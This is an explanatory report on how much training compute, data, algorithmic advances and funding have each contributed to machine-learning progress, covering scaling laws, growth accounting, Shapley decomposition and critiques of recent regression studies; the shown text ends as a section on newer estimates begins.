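# How much compute, data, algorithms and corporate funding have each contributed to progress in machine learning

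## What counts as compute, data, algorithms and funding, and how their shares are calculated

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from examples, without a programmer writing out the rules. The resulting program, called a model, consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts step by step to make the model's outputs fit the examples better. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn in this way to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in very large collections of text.

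Machine learning models have improved quickly since 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet set the standard for recognising what a photograph shows. By 2025 Google and OpenAI had models that solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. Over the same years developers used far more computing power, gathered more and better data and invented better methods, and companies paid for all of it. Because these things rose together, it is hard to tell from the historical record how much each contributed. Researchers have estimated the shares with statistics and experiments, and their answers differ widely. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it comes from what researchers choose to count and how they calculate the shares.

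### The inputs

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, names three drivers of progress at the frontier: compute, algorithmic advances and data. Compute covers the chips, software and infrastructure used to develop AI. Studies of progress mostly use a narrower measure, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (floating point operations, or FLOP) in a training run. Data is the material a model learns from, such as text, images and artificially generated examples. Both its amount and its quality matter. Algorithms are the methods used to build and train a model, including the network's architecture, the procedure that adjusts its parameters, and the way a compute budget is split between a larger model and more text. Better methods can improve a model without more compute. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less compute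 to train than its GPT-4.5, but it scores higher on a range of tests.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about 5× a year, training datasets have grown 2.5× a year, and algorithmic efficiency has improved by between 2× and 6× a year.

Data overlaps with both compute and algorithms. Every extra token of training text requires extra operations, so the quantity of data is already included in the figure for training compute. The quality of data is usually counted under algorithms. If a developer filters out junk text and the model then reaches the same score with less compute, the saving looks the same as one from a better algorithm. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), a statistical study of models from 2012 to 2023, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate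 better data from better use of data. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, therefore calls the combined gain "software progress" and suggests that the usual name, "algorithmic progress", is a misnomer.

Funding contributes to progress indirectly, by paying for chips, data, researchers and their experiments. Its share cannot be added to those of compute, data and algorithms to make 100%, because each dollar would be counted twice, once as money and again as what it bought. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a frontier training run already costs about $500 million in compute alone, and the next generation may cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. If those investments fail to bring in revenue, companies may cut back sharply, and the 5× annual growth in training compute would slow.

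### Training compute and scaling laws

The standard estimate of training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the layers to find how each parameter should change takes about four more, which brings the total to six. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

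When developers do not publish those numbers, researchers multiply the training time by the number of chips, each chip's peak speed and the fraction of that speed reached in practice. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) often assumed 30% in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. Either way, the figure covers a single training run and leaves out the experiments that came before it, although research and development accounts for most of AI companies' spending on compute.

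Scaling laws connect these quantities to performance. Ho and colleagues start from one that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. The term with N is the error from the model's limited size, and the term with D is the error from limited data. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from many training runs. If α is 0.3, ten times more parameters halve the size term, and halving it again takes another tenfold increase. Because equal proportional reductions in a term require multiplying the input by the same factor each time, nearly everyone in this field works in logarithms. Enlarging the model alone eventually brings little improvement, because the data term doesn't shrink.

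Test scores follow a related, S-shaped curve. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examined how 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 scored on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Each tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of the score by 0.79. The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the fraction of correct answers after a correction for guessing. An increase of 0.79 takes a corrected score of 30% to about 49%, but a score of 80% only to about 90%.

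### Effective compute and compute-equivalent gain

A better method lets a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations. On the Epoch AI essay's graph of capability against training compute, this improvement moves the line to the left. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference year. If current methods are three times as efficient as those of the reference year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ho and colleagues apply the same idea to the scaling law by replacing model size N and dataset size D with "effective" versions that grow exponentially with the calendar year, even when the actual sizes stay the same. The growth rate that best fits the data is their estimate of algorithmic progress.

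Separating the contribution of algorithms from that of compute requires knowing how much capability rises with compute. Comparing older and newer models doesn't isolate this effect, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead compares models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Models in one generation share a training recipe, so the differences between them should reflect compute alone. Given this estimate of the effect of compute, the part of any other model's capability that compute doesn't explain measures the quality of its recipe.

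For a single innovation the matching measure is the compute-equivalent gain, which Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced in order to compare improvements made after the main training run. The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C under the old method and measure its performance, p.
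2. Train a model with the same C under the new method and measure its performance, p*.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would have needed to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the old method would have needed five times the compute, the gain is 5.

Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make an innovation as useful overall as five times the compute. In an extreme case from their survey, training a model to follow instructions, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, improved results on instruction-following tests as much as increasing compute more than 3,900 times, but gave no improvement on many other language tasks.

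The gain also depends on the starting method and, for some innovations, on the size of the training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) therefore treat it as a function of compute rather than a single number in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Multiplying separate gains together is also unreliable. When they combined a set of improvements to language models, the joint gain was 7.9×, while multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7×.

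Distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, also distorts the accounting. The Epoch AI essay points out that researchers usually count only the smaller model's compute. They leave out the compute that went into the stronger model, so the saving looks like a gain in efficiency.

### Growth accounting

Economists have long divided economic growth into the part that comes from more labour, the part that comes from more capital and a remainder they attribute to technology. They call the remainder the Solow residual, after Robert Solow. Researchers apply the same procedure to machine learning.

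Suppose that training compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3× a year, the latter in line with three published estimates of roughly 3× to 4× that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects. Effective compute then grows 5 × 3 = 15× a year. To share out a product, one takes logarithms, which turn it into a sum:

ln 5 + ln 3 = 1.61 + 1.10 = 2.71

Compute's share of log growth is 1.61/2.71, or 59%, and the share of algorithms is 41%. These shares are the same over one year or two. The growth factors themselves are 5 and 3 over one year but 25 and 9 over two, so comparing them directly would make compute's lead look much bigger over the longer period.

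Algorithms' share of the growth is 30% if algorithmic gains are at the bottom of the 2× to 6× range and 53% if they are at the top. Whether compute or algorithms contributed more can therefore depend on a figure that nobody has measured well.

Researchers infer algorithmic progress indirectly. They measure how fast performance rose, work out how much growth in effective compute that implies, and subtract the growth in actual compute. They attribute the remainder to algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses this method with data from METR, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take humans. The remainder is about 3.5× a year, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2× to 37×.

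*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports an experiment in which over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, most of them with help from one of thirteen language models. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8.3%, and a tenfold increase in training compute cut it by about 6%. Compute grew roughly 6× a year over the period, so it explains 4.8 of the 8.3 points, or 58%. The remaining 3.5 points, or 42%, are the residual, which covers everything else. The paper's abstract gives 56% and 44%, but the difference hardly matters because the estimated effect of compute is too imprecise to rule out zero (p ≈ 0.31).

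A residual also includes more than the factor it is named after. Merali's includes better data and whatever users learned about working with the models. Errors in measuring the other factors also affect it. If effective compute grew 15× but actual compute grew 4× rather than 5×, the estimate of algorithmic efficiency growth rises from 3× to 3.75×, and its share from 41% to 49%.

### The Shapley decomposition

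Growth accounting can divide credit clearly when the effects of the inputs simply multiply. Often the inputs interact in more complicated ways, such as when a better algorithm brings larger gains to a developer with more compute. Each input's share then depends on the order in which the inputs are counted.

Take a model that scores 20 on some test. With more compute and the old algorithm it would score 40. With the better algorithm and the old compute it would score 30. With both it scores 70. There are 50 points to share out, and two orders in which to introduce the improvements:

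| Order | Points from compute | Points from the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 20 (from 20 to 40) | 30 (from 40 to 70) |
| Algorithm first | 40 (from 30 to 70) | 10 (from 20 to 30) |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

The Shapley decomposition, from cooperative game theory, averages each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs can be added. Compute gets 30 points and the algorithm 20, or 60% and 40%. Erdil and Besiroglu applied the method to compute, data and algorithms in image recognition, averaging over the six possible orders. They defend it as the only rule that has all of a short list of desirable properties, including that the shares add up to the whole gain and that inputs which contribute equally receive equal credit.

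Those are good reasons to prefer averaging to an arbitrary order, but the result still depends on a convention. More compute alone adds 20 points and the better algorithm alone adds 10, but together they add 50, so 20 points appear only when both are present. The Shapley method splits those 20 points equally, which gives compute 30 points in total. Dividing them in proportion to the separate gains would give compute about 33, and they could also all go to whichever input was added last. Compute's share of the improvement can therefore be anywhere from 40% to 80%, and no further testing of the model would settle which convention is right.

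The choice of method matters with real data as well. Ho and colleagues estimated that between 2014 and 2023 algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient while training compute grew about a million-fold. By growth accounting, compute's share of the progress is a little under two-thirds. The same paper's Shapley analysis, which divides the predicted improvement from one model to another among its causes, gives compute 60% to 95%, depending on the pair of models.

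### Four questions that people run together

The question of what drove progress can mean four things: what explains the differences between models, what raised the frontier, what reduced the resources needed to reach a fixed level of performance, or what would have happened without one of the inputs. The data that Mertens and colleagues assembled show that the answers can differ widely.

The Shapley method is used here to divide the variation in scores across all 809 models, rather than a gain over time. Compute explains 32% of the variation, while 47% is specific to individual models. These shares depend on which models are in the sample. If all the models had the same training budget, compute would explain none of the variation, even though every model needed compute to train.

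The results are different at the frontier. The best model in the earliest part of the data, Llama 2 70B, scored 30%, and the best in the latest part, GPT-4.5, scored 85%. Training compute rose about 5,000-fold between the two, if an outside estimate for GPT-4.5 is right. Compute's share of the top model's performance rose from 77% to 88%, but its share of the improvement between the two models was larger. The score rose by 2.5 in log-odds, and compute accounts for more than all of that, contributing 2.9. Methods common to the whole field added 0.7 and techniques particular to the company added 0.3, while GPT-4.5 lost 1.3 because it used its compute poorly by OpenAI's own standards.

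The shares can also be calculated with performance held fixed. The least compute that any of the major developers used to reach a score of 15% fell about 50-fold over the period. Because compute fell, its contribution is negative, and better methods account for all of the saving. The rate of saving depends on the performance level chosen. In image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, and the compute needed for 88% accuracy every 0.7 months, because early methods could hardly reach 88% with any amount of compute.

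The hardest question is what would have happened without one of the inputs, and shares are of little help in answering it. In the toy example, the score would be 30 without the extra compute, a loss of 40 points, and 40 without the better algorithm, a loss of 30. These losses add up to 70 points, more than the total gain of 50, because part of the gain required both inputs.

When the same subtraction is applied to GPT-4.5, the fitted equation gives a score of about 23% without the growth in compute, which is lower than Llama 2's score, and about 67% without the shared and company-specific progress. Neither figure is a safe guide to what would have happened. The 23% figure depends on the assumption that a much smaller model would have been as inefficient as GPT-4.5, and both depend on the assumption that developers with less of one input would not have changed the rest of their work. The Epoch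 AI essay notes that data on existing models cannot show how GPT-4 would have performed with ten times the compute and the techniques of its day, so finding out would require an experiment.

None of these decompositions includes funding as a separate term, but one can still ask how much compute, data and research there would have been if companies had spent less.

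## The view that compute drives progress at the frontier

Some researchers hold that the best models have improved mainly because developers trained them with more compute. They accept that methods have also improved, but argue that better methods mostly help developers reach existing performance with less compute, while new records come from larger training runs. Researchers first drew this argument from the history of AI, and recent statistical work has quantified it.

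### The historical argument

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers usually work as if the available compute were fixed, in which case one of the few ways to improve a system is to build in what people know about the problem. This helps at first, but the price of compute falls exponentially, and far more becomes available within slightly more than the length of a typical project. Methods that can use the extra compute then overtake the hand-built ones. Search, which examines large numbers of possibilities, and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving with more compute.

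The essay's examples come from four fields. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models that did much more computation beat systems with built-in knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

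Sutton's examples support a claim about which algorithms last, which is narrower than the claim that compute matters more than algorithms. Search and learning are themselves algorithms. Chess programs needed both deep search and fast chips to make much progress, so the examples cannot show how to divide the credit. Sutton also chose four cases rather than counting successes and failures. Since built-in knowledge helps in the short term, large gains from better methods over a few years would not contradict the essay. Finding out how much compute contributed to recent progress requires measurements.

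### A regression on 809 models

The most detailed recent evidence for the view is the analysis of 809 language models by Mertens and colleagues. Most of the models come from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and the rest are mainly large or proprietary models that the leaderboard lacked. The method has three steps:

1. Convert each model's MMLU-Pro score to log-odds, and take the base-10 logarithm of its training compute, estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens.
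2. Fit an equation in which the log-odds are the sum of a constant, 0.79 × log compute, an effect for the release period, an effect for the developer, and a remainder specific to the model.
3. Convert each effect into a multiple of compute, by dividing it by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result.

The equation groups models into three release periods. Models from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) score 0.69 higher in log-odds than models from the first (October 2022 to September 2023) when compute and developer are the same. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79, so a developer in the first period would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to get the same score. Mertens and colleagues call this gain shared algorithmic progress. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the gain is roughly 3.5× a year, in line with other published estimates.

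By the study's estimates, growth in compute contributed more to progress at the frontier than shared gains in efficiency did. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, so the 5,000-fold rise from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, which is 3.7 tenfold increases, adds 2.9. The 7.5-fold shared gain in efficiency adds 0.7, and a gain ten times as large would have added only 1.5. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to keep a lead at the frontier without superior access to compute, and that frontier progress may slow significantly if compute grows more slowly.

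The same analysis gave similar results on MATH Level 5, a test of difficult mathematics problems. Shared progress was somewhat larger there, at 11×, and compute's share of the top model's performance fell from 75% to 73%, whereas on MMLU-Pro it rose from 77% to 88%.

### The "secret sauce"

Mertens and colleagues use the same equation to estimate how much developers differ in "secret sauce", their term for whatever lets one company get more out of its compute than another, such as better data, fine-tuning or engineering. They estimate that DeepSeek uses compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers do, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Developer effects explain 14% to 34% of the variation in scores and shared progress explains 3% to 10%, depending on which models are included.

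The estimates are least certain for the companies best known for frontier models. The study estimates that OpenAI is about ten times as efficient as small developers, but the standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.2 times to more than 500 times. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are similarly uncertain. The study therefore provides good evidence that some companies have an efficiency advantage of their own, but little evidence of how large any such advantage is at the leading laboratories.

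Models from the same developer also differ widely in efficiency. After adjustment for release period, a model at the 90th percentile performs as well as one at the 10th percentile with 41 times more compute. Some of this gap probably reflects different purposes, since a model specialised for one kind of work may do badly on a broad test of knowledge. Many entries are also fine-tuned versions of the same base model, and 211 base models account for 770 leaderboard entries. When a version's own token count was missing, the researchers used the base model's count, so any difference in score between such versions appears as a difference in efficiency.

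Even so, compute varied more than efficiency did. Models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as models at the 5th. This spread helps explain why compute accounts for 32% of the variation across all 809 models, more than developers or release periods do.

### How well the frontier result holds up

The rise from 77% to 88% is weaker evidence than it looks, because both percentages depend on a choice of baseline. They divide up the level of each top model's performance, which has to be measured from some starting amount of compute. Log compute is zero at one operation, which is too little to train any model, so it provides no natural baseline. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages with a baseline of about 10¹⁸ FLOP, presumably near the smallest training run in the data. A baseline of 10²¹ FLOP would give 62% and 84%. The improvement from one model to the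 next does not depend on the baseline, so it is a better test.

That test requires a compute figure for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has not published, so the study uses an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. For large proprietary models, the researchers relied on parameter and token estimates from LifeArchitect.ai, the website of the analyst Alan D. Thompson (not the study's co-author Neil Thompson), and they acknowledge that these are very uncertain. Thompson (2026) describes combining evidence from prices, available chips, private information and jumps in benchmark scores, including MMLU-Pro. This makes the regression partly circular. If a high score raises the estimate of a model's size, the data will show a link between score and compute even if the estimate is wrong.

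Other estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute are far lower. Epoch AI lists 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a sixtieth of the study's figure, but it also derived that number from benchmark scores, using a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An estimate based on hardware is more independent. In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the company trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If each chip averaged 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the total would be between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI would have needed about 700,000 such chips to reach the study's figure in 165 days.

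If only this figure is corrected, compute is still the largest contributor. At 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the middle of the hardware range, GPT-4.5 used about 340 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. That increase accounts for 2.0 of the 2.5 points gained in log-odds, whereas with the uncorrected figure it accounted for more than the whole gain. The correction matters more for GPT-4.5's apparent waste of compute, which shrinks from 1.3 points to about 0.4. Most of that waste therefore seems to have come from the original compute estimate.

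A bigger problem is that the comparison starts with Llama 2 70B, which was the best model of the first period in the study's data but not the best in the world. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023, four months before Llama 2. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 26 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. The comparison therefore counts the gap between Llama 2 and GPT-4 as progress at the frontier.

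Starting from GPT-4 gives a much smaller rise. The hardware estimates put GPT-4.5 at between 6 and 27 times GPT-4's compute. A 25-fold rise is also what two years of growth at 5× a year would produce, and the two releases were almost two years apart. Both models come from OpenAI, so the developer effect cancels out. Leaving aside whatever was particular to each model, compute and shared progress compare as follows:

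| Rise in compute | Where the figure comes from | Log-odds from compute | Log-odds from shared progress | Compute's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000× | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, as in the study | 2.9 | 0.7 | 81% |
| 25× | GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, near the top of the hardware range | 1.1 | 0.7 | 61% |
| 6× | GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, bottom of the hardware range | 0.6 | 0.7 | 47% |
| 3× | GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, from benchmark scores | 0.4 | 0.7 | 35% |

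With a 25-fold rise, compute still contributes more than shared progress, but the ratio is about three to two instead of four to one. At the bottom of the hardware range, compute contributes slightly less than shared progress.

All these rows are calculated as if a tenfold increase in compute were worth 0.79 at any scale. Mertens and colleagues also fitted their equation to the 61 largest models from major developers, which are closer to the frontier. Among these models, a tenfold increase was worth only 0.47, and the effect of the release period was 0.80, equivalent to about 50 times more compute. With these values, a 25-fold rise in compute accounts for 45% of the progress. The estimates come from a small sample, though, and rely heavily on uncertain compute figures. Random errors in those figures make the effect of compute look smaller than it is, so the true value could well be higher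 than 0.47.

The best models have also not always used the most compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, although the compute used in the largest training runs was growing 5× a year. Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large model from Meta, used more but did not clearly beat its rivals. GPT-4.5 disappointed many people. According to Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

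Someone who credits compute can reply that companies were still using more of it in other ways. Epoch AI attributed the slower growth to a shift to post-training, which was still cheap to expand, and expected larger training runs to return. It also estimates that OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. This defence is reasonable, but it changes the claim to one about a company's total compute. The regression cannot show what that total contributed, because it measures only the compute of individual training runs.

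### What the compute formula leaves out

The formula 6 × parameters × tokens estimates training compute well for models that use all their parameters on every token, but many large models do not. A mixture-of-experts model contains many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Its compute depends on these active parameters, so using the total parameter count in the formula gives too high an estimate.

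GPT-4 shows how large the error can be. Thompson (2023) estimated in *GPT-4* that the model had 1.76 trillion parameters and that OpenAI trained it on 16 trillion tokens. With those numbers, the formula gives 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about eight times Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* puts GPT-4's active parameters at about 200 billion. Using that number instead gives 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate.

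The same error affects the study's main check on its frontier result. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates. The best remaining model is DeepSeek V3, which scores 73%, and they report that compute is still the dominant source of progress. Their figures have compute adding 1.5 to the log-odds, out of a rise of about 1.8 from Llama 2 70B. (The table prints a total of 2.5, which matches neither the two scores nor the sum of the parts.)

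But V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The study's compute figure, 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, matches the formula only if all 671 billion parameters are counted. Counting only active parameters gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly four times the compute of Llama 2 70B, and Epoch AI does not include V3 among the models it estimates used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A fourfold rise in compute adds about 0.5, which is less than the 0.7 from shared progress. This correction is rough, because using active parameters throughout would also change the other coefficients somewhat. Still, the choice between total and active parameters determines which factor contributes most. Using total parameters also credits compute with a gain from a better method, because mixture of experts saves operations and the formula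 counts the saved operations as extra compute.

Other omissions make compute look less important, such as leaving out the compute used to train the larger model in distillation. The study's 50-fold fall in the compute needed for a 15% score is measured from Google's Flan-UL2, which used 10²³·¹ FLOP, to Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which used 10²¹·⁴. Nvidia made Minitron by removing parts of a 15-billion-parameter model and training what was left to imitate the original. Training the larger model on 8 trillion tokens had taken about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than five times Flan-UL2's compute. If all of that counted towards Minitron, the 50-fold saving would disappear. However, Nvidia could reuse the larger model for other purposes, so counting all of its training compute towards one small model would overstate the compute Minitron needed.

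The formula also leaves out the compute that a reasoning model uses to work through a problem before it answers, so Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1. When they included these models, compute was still the largest factor at the frontier, but by a smaller margin. Reasoning models were among the best by the end of the study's period, so the main result describes only part of the frontier.

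### Time saved in professional work

Merali measured how quickly people worked with different models, rather than what the models could do alone on benchmarks, and attributed 56% of the yearly time savings to compute and 44% to everything else.

Merali recruited most of the participants through Prolific, an online research platform, and turned away about 90% of applicants after a screening test. Merali then randomly assigned each participant to one of thirteen models or to a control group without AI. The tasks, such as revising a flawed investment report or analysing a statistical test, came from the participants' own professions and took 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if experienced professionals graded it at least 5 out of 7.

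Random assignment makes it unlikely that newer models seemed better only because better workers used them. But it cannot separate the effect of compute from that of methods, because the models differed in both. Merali separated them afterwards by growth accounting, subtracting compute's estimated contribution from the total yearly gain.

The subtraction has two weaknesses, which bias the result in opposite directions. The compute estimate does not hold the release date fixed. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so this estimate probably includes some of the benefit of better methods. The yearly estimate includes the control group and treats its members as if they had used a model from November 2022. It therefore counts part of the benefit of having any AI at all as yearly progress, which inflates the 44%.

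The estimate for compute is also very imprecise. The 95% interval for the effect of a tenfold increase in compute runs from about 16% less working time to about 6% more. That range includes both compute explaining more than the whole yearly improvement and compute making people slower, so the 56% figure only weakly supports the view that compute matters more.

Compute had a clearer effect when the models worked alone. On analytical and writing tasks, the grade of the models' own answers rose by about half a point out of 7 with a tenfold increase in compute. This estimate does not separate compute from release date either, so better methods may account for part of the gain. People using the models got grades of about 4.3 whichever model they had, even though the strongest models scored between 5 and 6 on their own.

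## The view that better algorithms contribute as much as compute

Other researchers think that better algorithms have contributed about as much to progress as compute has. Their evidence is mostly estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen. If developers use 5× more training compute each year, algorithms contribute equally only if they also become about 5× more efficient each year. Some published estimates are higher than that and others are lower.

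Equal contributions from algorithms and hardware would not be unusual in computing. Researchers in older fields can compare the two by running old programs on new machines and new programs on old machines. Ho and colleagues describe a test of this kind by Johannes Fichte and colleagues, who used SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. Solvers from 2019 running on 1999-era hardware solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on 2019 hardware. Erdil and Besiroglu cite similar work on mathematical optimisation, in which hardware became about 20 times faster and algorithms improved about ninefold on one class of problem and fiftyfold on another. Training a neural network from 2012 with today's largest compute budgets would cost far too much, so machine learning researchers must estimate the contribution of algorithms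 less directly.

### Image recognition

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. They trained AlexNet on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and its top five guesses included the correct label for 79.1% of the test images. They then trained newer networks from public code until each reached the same accuracy. They calculated the compute each network used by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images in the dataset and the number of passes through it. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the required compute had halved about every 16 months.

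EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer passes through the data than AlexNet, and each pass took half as many operations. GoogleNet needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but each pass took more than twice as many operations, so the total saving in compute was only 4.3-fold.

The 44-fold figure depends on some details of the experiment. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if training had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed the schedule for shrinking the training adjustments in the newer networks, but kept AlexNet's original schedule. This often raised the measured gain by two to four times. A better schedule is arguably algorithmic progress too, but AlexNet might also have benefited from one.

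The 44-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency was larger than the gain expected from hardware. Over the same seven years, Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the density of computer chips doubles every two years, would have made hardware about 11 times more efficient. But developers also bought more chips and ran them for longer. Hernandez and Brown report that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, while algorithms had become 25 times more efficient by 2018. They multiply these figures to estimate that effective compute rose 7.5-million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 80% of that rise and algorithms for 20%. Better algorithms therefore contributed more than better chips, but much less than the growth in total compute.

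Erdil and Besiroglu compared algorithms with the compute that developers used, and still found the two about equally important in image recognition. Their equation treats accuracy as the product of two S-shaped curves, one for effective compute and one for effective data, so a shortage of either limits accuracy. Both can grow from year to year even if developers use no more compute or images. They estimate that better algorithms doubled effective compute about every nine months, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 25 months. Their estimate of how much algorithms improved at using data is too uncertain to rule out no improvement.

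In their Shapley analysis, algorithms and compute each account for 44% of the improvement from AlexNet to ViT-H/14, a large image model from 2020, and data accounts for 12%. Across all the pairs of models they compared, algorithms account for 25% to 70% of the improvement and compute for 30% to 55%. Algorithms mattered more in the early years. They account for 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to the 2015 model ResNet-50, but for 30% or less of the improvement from ResNeXt-101, a slightly later network, to two of the three newest models.

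This result is compatible with the 80% share for compute above, because the 80% is a share of growth in effective compute, while Erdil and Besiroglu divided the gain in accuracy. They also studied only image classifiers, whereas the 300,000-fold growth is for the largest training runs of any kind.

They also estimated faster algorithmic progress than Hernandez and Brown did, with compute requirements halving every nine months rather than every 16. They think this is partly because Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet's accuracy as their target, which is easy by later standards, and easier targets give slower rates. Progress was also faster on other tasks. Ho and colleagues cite Hernandez and Brown's finding that a 2017 transformer, the network design behind most current language models, matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute, a gain of nearly 4× a year.

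### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho and colleagues applied a similar method to language models. They added yearly improvement to the scaling law for the loss, L:

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y−Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y−Y₀))

Y is a model's publication year and Y₀ is a reference year. The constant a measures how quickly the error from limited size falls over time when the number of parameters, N, stays the same. The constant b does the same for the error from limited data when the amount of data, D, stays the same. If a and b were both zero, a model from 2023 would predict text no better than one from 2012 with the same size and data.

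The time better methods take to halve the parameters needed is (α/a) × ln 2, and the time they take to halve the data needed is (β/b) × ln 2. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so the two savings multiply. If the parameters needed halved every 24 months and the data needed halved every 12 months, the compute needed would halve every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

To estimate the constants, Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models on three standard text collections, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. About 231 had all the information they needed. They used at most three models from any one paper, so that a few papers with many similar models would not dominate. They then tried around 90 versions of the equation and tested each by predicting the results of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version explained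 about 91% of the variation in those results.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, a gain of 2.8× a year. The first version of the paper gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, or 1.8× to 5.3× a year. The version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, keeps the 8-month estimate but gives a much wider 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months, or about 1.5× to 64× a year. The estimate from the paper's preferred equation alone changed from 8.4 months to 6.1 months.

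Ho and colleagues concluded that compute had contributed more than algorithms because it grew even faster. In the Shapley analysis in the first version of their paper, the share attributed to algorithms is highest, at about 41%, for the step from an early recurrent network in 2012 to an improved design in 2016, and lowest, at 5%, for the step from a 2018 transformer to OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019.

The low figure follows partly from how the equation works. In it, algorithms improve only with time, so when two models are a year apart and the second is much larger, compute gets nearly all the credit. The equation has no term for whether OpenAI's methods were better than average for 2019. The share credited to algorithms could also have fallen without research slowing down. When Ho and colleagues allowed the rate of algorithmic progress to change at different dates, they found no slowdown after the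 transformer appeared in 2017. They favor the explanation that companies began to increase compute much faster.

### Estimates from newer models

Predicting text from Wikipedia is very different from what people now use language models for. More recent estimates use tests of reasoning, mathematics and programming, and most give faster rates of algorithmic progress.

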